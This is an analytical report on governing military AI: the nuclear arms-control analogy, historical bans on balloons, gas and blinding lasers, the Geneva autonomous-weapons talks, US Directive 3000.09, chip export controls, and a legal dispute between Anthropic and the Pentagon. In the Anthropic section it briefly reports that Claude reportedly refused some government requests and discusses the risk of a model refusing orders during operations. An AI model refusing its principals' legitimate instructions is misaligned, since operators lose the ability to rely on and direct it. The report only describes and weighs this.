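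The number of chips a country has also doesn't reliably show how good its models are. The Institute for Progress found that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Allen and Chan's claim about physical markers is therefore wrong for the training of the largest models but still right for most other military AI. A satellite can find the site where a company trains a frontier model, but not the copies, each of which needs only a few servers, or the office where an engineer adapts a small model for a drone.

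### The dispute over the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for governing AI. They write that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all." They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips, the closest equivalent in AI, do not, because smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. They would rather build on existing bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that set common standards for widely available technologies.

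They also argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one old bomb changes a state's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception. If they are right, a treaty on AI has no obvious threshold like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which could separate states that had tested a weapon from those that had not.

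These arguments are convincing against an agency that would control AI as a whole, but less so against limits on particular weapons. Nuclear treaties have regulated matters of degree. A 1974 agreement capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, and New START capped the number of warheads. Both sides must be able to measure what is limited, but they don't need a sharp line between having a technology and lacking it. Smuggling is also weaker evidence than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Pakistan obtained enrichment technology through a smuggling network despite export controls, yet few people conclude that nuclear export controls were useless. Even Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls can gain time.

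Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, accept most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons but still choose nuclear arms control as their model. One reason is that it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify. Another is that AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The record is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but familiarity is a poor one because it makes an analogy persuasive whether or not it is accurate. Their account of verification also shows that little may carry over to AI. Nuclear inspectors depend on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and no method yet gives comparable evidence about what an AI system will do.

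Other scholars draw narrower lessons from nuclear arms control that do not require AI to resemble uranium. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, argued that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Both lessons concern how governments behave, so they could apply to software as well as to bombs. But it is uncertain how much norms achieved with nuclear weapons, because states also had other reasons for restraint.

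Maas's third lesson is that complicated systems whose parts act on each other quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, even when every operator is competent. Sociologists call these failures "normal accidents". Maas expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to them and concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate. The lesson holds however destructive AI is and however easily people can copy it. It applies especially to nuclear command, which was already complicated and fast-moving before anyone added AI.

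Hatz's review groups 43 works by the part of nuclear history they use: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Researchers often use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for a new institution, but most of these analyses also stress that it would fit AI poorly. Proposals to govern chips draw mainly on the control of fissile material. Even their supporters concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

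Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. One warning comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argued that a laboratory about to build a powerful AI could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work, because rivals would be close behind.

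Her defence is fair, but if similarities and differences both support the analogy, hardly any finding could count against it. Her selection of works also favours the analogy, because she left out those that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. The review is good evidence that scholars find nuclear history worth studying, but it provides much less evidence about whether any particular nuclear tool would work on AI.

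### Which nuclear tools still work

The answer depends on which difference matters for each tool.

| How AI differs from nuclear weapons | Tools this disables | Tools this leaves usable |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model costs almost nothing | Secrecy, once a developer has published the weights; accounts that track every item, as inspectors do for plutonium | Guarding the weights of unreleased models; controls on advanced chips |
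| Civilian uses are everywhere | A general ban; a world monopoly like the one proposed in 1946 | Limits on particular weapons or functions |
| Large data centres are visible, but what happens inside is not | Inspection that relies on seeing a building to know its purpose | Rough counts of compute |
| Small models need only ordinary chips | Export controls and inspections aimed at the software | Limits on the missiles and larger drones that carry it |
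| No explosion marks a new capability | Test bans that rely on seismic stations | Hotlines; locks and safety rules for a state's own weapons |

Limits on compute would become outdated much faster than the limits on warheads they resemble. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a cap set at today's record would be an eighth of the new record in 21 months, which is less time than many arms treaties take to negotiate. Better algorithms would weaken the cap further, since developers could train a better model with the same chips. A limit on large data centres also would not restrict a small model running in a drone.

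Hotlines work equally well whatever the technology, because they connect people. Locks also work on AI weapons, at least those a state owns. For example, an army can require a code before a drone arms its warhead. Helping a rival install similar safeguards is harder. According to Hatz, Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Sharing safeguards built into AI software would probably be hard for the same reason.

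The differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter least for a rule that keeps AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI software is easy to copy, but that does not greatly widen the problem because only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rule would not get in the way of civilian uses either, since no business needs to automate a nuclear launch. It would still be hard to monitor, because a launch system could run on a few computers inside a command post instead of in a giant data centre.

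## Was the study right that military AI cannot be prevented?

Allen and Chan never set out step by step why nobody could prevent the expanded use of AI in war. Their reasoning seems to depend on three premises:

1. An armed force that uses AI has an advantage over one that does not.
2. Rival governments cannot trust each other to give up this advantage.
3. Companies are developing AI for commercial reasons, so armed forces will be able to get the technology whatever their governments agree.

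If these claims are true, an agreement to abstain from military AI is unlikely to last. Each government will suspect the others of preparing to break it and will make its own preparations, which will be cheap because industry has already done most of the development work.

All three premises are plausible for AI in general, but restraint is still possible even if all of them are true. An advantage can be too small to justify the risks. Governments that distrust each other may still hold back if each can retaliate. Industry has supplied chlorine in large quantities for more than a century, yet most armed forces do not use it as a weapon. So whether restraint fails depends on the weapon, and Allen and Chan took their main example from aircraft.

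### The Hague moratorium of 1899

At the First Hague Peace Conference in 1899, before the aeroplane existed, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. William Crozier, an army captain in the American delegation, argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people who were not involved in the fighting, which would not help the attacker either. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), Crozier proposed the five-year limit because he expected the technology to improve. Governments were therefore giving up very little. They could also still use aircraft for other purposes, such as observing enemy troops, although Simonite described the agreement as a ban on military use of aircraft.

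Allen and Chan wrote that governments abandoned the moratorium at a second conference in 1907, once they had seen what aircraft could do in war. European military fleets then grew from 50 aircraft in 1910 to 700 by 1914. But the moratorium had already expired in September 1905, before the 1907 conference. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*, while Britain had not joined.

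In August 1907 Belgium proposed a renewal. Lord Reay, a British delegate, argued that armies and navies had enough room to fight on land and sea and should leave the air alone. *Peace Conference* (1907), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, gave the committee vote as 30 states in favour, five against and nine abstaining. France and Russia were among the five. Germany supported the renewal only if everyone else did.

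Of the 44 states, 27 adopted a new declaration, which was to last until the close of a third peace conference. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign it. Britain and the United States ratified it, while Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified, according to the database's entry for the new text, *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Most of the great powers voted according to their interests. France was the leading air power, Germany had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia was expanding quickly. Britain and the United States had almost no military aircraft to give up.

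The new declaration applied only to wars between its parties, and lapsed if a state outside it joined the fighting. It therefore did not apply when Italy bombed Turkish troops in Libya in 1911 and 1912. A legal comment from the time, *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, repeated a press report that one bomb from an Italian airship had killed four noncombatants in a street near Tripoli. The declaration did not apply in either world war.

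This record supports the premise that armed forces want whatever gives them an advantage, since the states with the most promising air forces refused to renew. It supports the premise about mistrust much less, because France and Russia rejected the renewal openly rather than signing it and then cheating. Germany's conditional support suggests that a few different votes might have brought in all the great powers, although Germany may have offered it knowing that France would refuse.

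The growth in aircraft is also weaker evidence than it looks. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *World War I Begins* counts 180 German, 136 French and 48 British aircraft in August 1914, or 364 in all, so a total of 700 would have to include many from other countries. More importantly, most of these aircraft were for observation. Governments could have bought nearly all of them under a permanent ban on bombing.

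Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain during the First World War, killing about 1,400 people, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). Scharre and Lamberth treat such attacks as a failure of the Hague prohibitions, but Germany had never accepted the renewed declaration. It had accepted only a narrower rule, which France proposed in 1907, against bombarding undefended towns "by any means whatsoever". This rule left plenty of room for argument about which towns were undefended.

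The third peace conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force. Ted Richard, the American military lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute article, recommends that the United States withdraw from it. Ukraine has begun sending balloons with explosives and GPS triggers into Russia, and Richard thinks American forces might want something similar. The parties gave up nothing by following the declaration as long as balloons were poor weapons.

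### Weapons that states gave up

The 1899 conference also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, and that ban collapsed in 1915. On April 22 German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine near Ypres. Germany argued that it had complied with the ban because its soldiers had opened canisters by hand instead of firing shells. Britain and France responded with their own gas attacks, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

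Mistrust did matter here. Germany feared that France would use gas first. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that mistaken American newspaper reports about a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

The Second World War is much harder to reconcile with the inevitability argument. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas, but Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany and its enemies had no reason to trust each other, and they were already bombing each other's cities. Yet gas was almost absent from the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason was experience from the previous war, in which gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had done little to decide the outcome. Governments now expected that using it would bring retaliation and little advantage. Japan did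 use gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

Later treaties banned possession as well as use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of declared stocks by 2022. But Syria used gas before and after it joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while building a large secret weapons programme that continued into the 1990s. These bans have only partly worked, though very few states now see either kind of weapon as a normal part of an arsenal.

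States have kept more strictly to a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban is narrow and still lets soldiers dazzle an enemy temporarily, which gives them much of the same benefit.

### Why some bans held

Scharre and Lamberth explain these results partly by the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness, and partly by how workable a limit is. A limit is more likely to work if it is clear, soldiers can obey it in combat, states can tell whether others are complying, and only a few states need to agree.

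| Weapon | Military value | The rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low, since dazzling does much the same job | No lasers designed to blind permanently | States have complied so far |
| Poison gas | Modest against troops with masks | No use, and since 1993 no possession | Most states comply; Syria and a few others have used it |
| Biological weapons | Low for states with nuclear weapons | No possession, but no inspections | Most states comply; the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
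| Bombing from aircraft | High | No attacks on undefended towns | Failed in both world wars |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | Attacks only after warning the ship and protecting its crew | Failed in both world wars |

The rules for aircraft and submarines, which allowed some attacks and forbade others, proved very hard to follow in war. For example, a submarine captain who surfaced to warn a merchant ship exposed his own vessel to attack. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on aircraft and submarines might have worked better. That seems doubtful for aircraft, because the leading air powers refused to sign the 1907 declaration, which would have banned all bombing from the air.

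The conditions are also easier to apply in hindsight. In 1914 nobody knew that gas would turn out to be of modest value, and Germany hoped it might break the stalemate in the trenches. A government today may likewise refuse a ban on a new AI weapon because it does not yet know what it would be giving up.

A general ban on military AI would fail on nearly every condition. AI is useful for many military tasks, many states have it, and few people agree on exactly what it is. Scharre and Lamberth compare promising not to use AI to promising, in the late nineteenth century, to fight without industrial technology. No state could have kept that promise, but states did agree to give up particular products of industry, including poison gas and bullets designed to explode inside the body.

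Autonomous weapons are harder to ban. Many people find them horrible, but they are useful, many countries can build them, and it is unclear which ones a ban should cover, because ships already carry defensive guns that choose their own targets. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged since 2021, would be clearer and would let states keep those guns. However, infantry are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so armed forces might still think they were giving up a lot.

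### AI on the battlefield since 2017

The war in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable because both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. Engineers on both sides have fitted drones with software that can follow a target after the pilot has chosen it and complete the attack if the signal fails. These drones are not fully autonomous because a person still picks the target, but letting the software pick would be a fairly small technical step.

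Russian and Ukrainian troops also counter jamming with drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, so the pilot stays in control without a radio signal. The cable limits where a drone can fly, but its use shows that militaries do not always need more autonomy to get better drones.

The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that drones that independently strike targets have, according to activists, appeared in a few conflict zones, but that there has been no widespread rollout. The slow spread does not prove restraint, because armed forces may doubt that the software can distinguish enemy soldiers from their own.

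Software that helps people find targets has met much less resistance. In 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran, killing its supreme leader and many senior commanders. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits AI-powered intelligence with much of the campaign's precision. The article is openly critical of military AI and does not say which systems found which targets or how many, so it is weak evidence of how much difference AI made.

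The study gives more specific figures for one supplier, Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. One of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 were accurate. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises the company, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security agencies did. He has an interest in saying so, and an accuracy rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. But the contract shows that an armed force will pay for AI that is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

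These uses fit the inevitability argument well. Sorting through images faster gives an analyst an obvious advantage, and much of the underlying technology comes from commercial companies. Diplomats have also made far less effort to restrict such software than to restrict autonomous weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

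Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding. The vote showed more about how many governments were worried than about what the leading military powers would accept.

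Before the Geneva conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On November 21, after a week of talks, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for more. The Associated Press reported that campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate" and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The campaigners' assessment seems closer to the truth, because although diplomats may now be able to draft text, a single government can still stop them from adopting it in 2028.

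The consensus rule does not fully explain the result, because states adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same rule. The leading military powers thought they had little to lose by giving up those lasers, and they evidently do not think the same about autonomous weapons.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Scharre and Lamberth count both bans as largely successful. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them less respectable and discourage some buyers, though it would probably not bind the states with the most advanced programmes.

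### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners answer that governments that call military AI inevitable help to make it so. If a powerful state blocks a treaty because it expects its rivals to build autonomous weapons, the rivals have one more reason to build them. The state can then point to those weapons as proof that a treaty would never have worked.

The International Arbitration League made a similar case before the First World War. In February 1912, three months after Italy's first air attack in Libya, it published a memorial against armed airships, arguing that nations now had "both the conscience and the machinery necessary" to check a new development in warfare, according to Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010). Britain had set up its Air Battalion only the previous year, so the great powers did not yet depend on aircraft. They never tried the restraint the League wanted, so we cannot know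 whether it would have failed, although the war that began in 1914 seemed to prove the League wrong.

The history of gas gives the campaigners some support, because Germany prepared to use gas partly because it believed France would use it first. A defence minister who announces that every rival will automate its weapons may have a similar effect. But mistrust is only part of the problem. France was ahead in the air in 1907 and had reasons to keep its lead even if its rivals had promised to abstain. The United States and Russia may want autonomous weapons for the same reason. If so, reassurance would not be enough to change their minds.

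### How far the claim holds

Allen and Chan were right about military AI as a whole. Armed forces have continued to adopt it since 2017, and no international agreement has come close to stopping them. The discussions in Geneva cover only a few uses of military AI.

Even if military AI as a whole cannot be prevented, states may still be able to rule out particular uses. The prospects for any limit depend mainly on how much an armed force would lose by accepting it and how clearly governments could define it. By this standard, a ban on all autonomous weapons has poor prospects, and they may get worse. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a technology is difficult to withdraw once armed forces have built it into their operations.

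A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons has better prospects, because states would be giving up something few commanders want. Compliance would still be hard to monitor, whereas governments in the Second World War could be sure they would notice if an enemy used gas.

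## What does managing military AI without a ban consist of?

Governments have built much of what Allen and Chan called technology management, and most of it is voluntary. Some national rules bind a government's own armed forces, and American export controls bind companies. Apart from the ordinary law of war, no agreement obliges states to limit military AI as a whole.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | What it requires | What happens on breach |
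|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Senior review of most autonomous weapons; "appropriate" human judgment | The department deals with it internally |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | States that endorse it, voluntarily | Testing, training, legal review, a means of switching systems off | Nothing |
| Documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | States that endorse them, voluntarily | Much the same, plus records and exchanges of information | Nothing |
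| UN resolutions on military AI | Nobody | Reports and discussions | Nothing |
| US controls on AI chips | Companies that make, sell or ship the chips | A licence for restricted exports | Fines, and prison for individuals |
| Contracts with AI companies | The company and its military customer | Whatever the two agree | Either side can go to court or end the contract |

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

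The current version of Directive 3000.09, which took effect in January 2023, keeps the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". If an operator has already chosen the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. The Department of Defense allows that target to be a particular group, but not a general type. A drone sent after one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

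Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to bystanders, and keeps each attack within a set time and area. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or request instructions from its operator. Before fielding, a similar panel checks that the weapon has passed realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and that operators can switch it off. The panel also checks for a plan to monitor the weapon in service and a way to reprogram it quickly.

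Supervised defences of bases and ships were already exempt from the review, and the 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise in a war, when mistakes would also do the most harm.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not say which weapons, if any, had gone through it. The Pentagon was still saying little about specific weapons in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

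Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. One argument for leaving it open is that no fixed standard would suit both a gun that has seconds to shoot down a missile and a drone that circles over a town for hours. But a vague standard is hard to break, and officials sometimes describe it incorrectly. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Allen had corrected the same mistake four years earlier.

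A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapons, not software that finds targets and recommends them to an officer, even if the officer approves nearly everything the software proposes. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules.

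American doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the same guidance, it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, which could be true of current practice without contradicting guidance about future systems.

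The directive is under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Two weeks after the September 3 deadline, Military Times still cited the 2023 text as the rule, and no replacement had appeared publicly by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such accidents to turn host countries against American bases.

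Congress has some influence over the result. The Pentagon must notify it within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The draft would also require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of how the software selected its targets. Liang reported that the House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

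Other governments use different words for the standard. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, while 42 states called in 2025 for "meaningful human control". Allies who fight together could therefore disagree about whether a weapon is acceptable.

### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which includes many of the ideas in the US directive. States that endorse it say they will review the legality of new systems, test them for well-defined uses, train the people who operate them, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that does not work as intended. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

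The declaration's standing is now uncertain. In February 2026, a group of states meeting in Spain listed related efforts on military AI, including UN resolutions and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but left out the declaration. This may only be because the United States, which sponsored it, was not part of the group. Still, a voluntary pledge depends heavily on a government continuing to promote it, and the United States has since voted against even modest UN work on military AI.

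The meeting in Spain was the third REAIM summit. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in 2023, and the second summit was held in Seoul in 2024. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that more than 50 states endorsed the first summit's document and more than 60 endorsed the second's. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first.

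At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including the nuclear-armed states France, Britain and Pakistan. Neither the United States nor China signed, though at least one of them had signed each of the two earlier documents. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements.

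*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the text from the A Coruña summit, makes practical recommendations. It recommends that armed forces keep audit trails, report incidents, reassess risks as a system changes, and name an official responsible for AI. It also says decision support should "support, not replace" human judgment, so it covers the software that the American directive leaves out. It suggests that states might exchange information about their policies or visit each other's research centres, but only where this is "consistent with national security". Governments would face no formal consequence for ignoring these recommendations. The text is most useful to a smaller military that wants to adopt AI carefully and has no rules yet. RSIS doubts there will be another summit.

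### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has addressed both military AI in general and AI in nuclear command, on which it passed resolution 80/23 in 2025. Its first resolution on military AI in general, in 2024, encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks and asked the secretary-general to collect their views. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a committee vote of 165 to 2 on the draft, with the United States in favour and only North Korea and Russia against.

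A year later, the United States voted against the follow-up resolution, which the General Assembly passed by 167 to 5, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation objected that the text could be a first step towards "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change in the American position to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI.

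The American objection is a weak description of the resolution, which did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because General Assembly resolutions sometimes lead to treaties. One in 2016 led to the treaty banning nuclear weapons the following year. But the United States never joined that treaty and is not bound by it, so talks about AI would hardly have bound it either.

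### Controls on chips

The closest thing in AI to nuclear non-proliferation is a set of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It said the aim was to slow China's military modernisation. The controls also cover foreign factories that use American technology, so TSMC cannot freely make such chips for Chinese customers.

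States without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for access to civilian technology. Export controls involve no such exchange with China, which has promised nothing about military AI and has been offered nothing in return for a promise. Its delegate complained at the UN in 2024 that the small share of trade under export controls can include the technologies that developing countries need most. Pakistan's delegate said that exceptions made for political reasons had damaged the controls' credibility. Neither government is neutral, but states that never agreed to the controls have little reason to help enforce them.

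By late 2026 the chip controls had several gaps. Smugglers evaded them, and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries over the internet, which the original rules did not cover. Developers can also benefit from chips they have never used through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. NSPM-11 gave several agencies 120 days to form partnerships with companies to counter distillation. The US government has also loosened the rules. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

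The chip controls have probably still limited how much computing power China has, and so how many large models its armed forces can train and run at once. They have done much less to limit how good the best Chinese models are, and almost nothing to limit the small models in drones. They also govern only who can get the chips, and don't require any army that has them, including the American army, to use them safely.

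### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Allen and Chan warned that officials would have less control over AI than their predecessors had over nuclear weapons, because private companies were paying for AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a legal dispute over this control.

Claude was already running on classified American systems when Hegseth ordered on January 9 that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in military work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania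 care dezvoltă Claude*.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight within the law, and that they need tools that will work when ordered. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a product they cannot use is a risk to the supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes these remarks from a television interview. The restrictions Michael described are much broader than the two at the centre of the dispute.

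Anthropic says the government punished it for keeping a few narrow limits and speaking publicly about them. It argued that the law requires evidence of malice, that Hegseth never found any, and that he had less drastic options. It also says he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. In its latest petition, quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

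In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals.

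Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

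The government's worry about dependence is reasonable whatever the courts decide. An army that relies on a model it did not train cannot be sure how the model will behave, and people could die if it refuses an instruction during an operation. But the court's reasoning would apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its own models and most can update them. The only reason the court gives for treating Anthropic as a greater risk than its competitors is that Anthropic insisted on restrictions.

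NSPM-11 applies the government's position to every supplier. It tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or "prevent use of" an AI system that American forces depend on. Read strictly, this could rule out safeguards like Anthropic's. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also calls for buying from several vendors, which makes it easier to replace one that refuses.

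Allen and Chan were right that governments no longer own the technology, but the government still has a lot of power over the companies that do. Company terms are a poor substitute for public rules because a company can change them when its interests change, and a customer that dislikes them can go to a competitor. Supporters of the safeguards might answer that developers know their models' weaknesses best and that Congress has yet to set limits. Those are good reasons to listen to developers, but they don't settle who should make the final decision.

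### What became of the safety recommendations

The Pentagon, which has more than 300 AI projects, created a safety organisation of the kind Allen and Chan recommended. Its Responsible AI Division helps teach project teams the department's guidelines. In 2023 the division had authority to hire ten people, but by February 2026 only three of those posts were filled, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

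These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It also surveyed officials on ten of the projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, but four said the guidelines did not match their project's requirements, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence, since a staff of three cannot closely follow hundreds of projects.

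Related bodies have also been weakened or face cuts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing by two-thirds, Liang reported, while the Senate draft would give that office more work on autonomous weapons. An inspector general's review of the department's programme for reducing civilian harm found that staff had left, funding for a data system had ended, and a senior committee had stopped meeting, Military Times reported. In the intelligence agencies, the closest match to what Allen and Chan wanted is the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. It works mainly on protecting AI from theft and attack, which is only part of making it safe.

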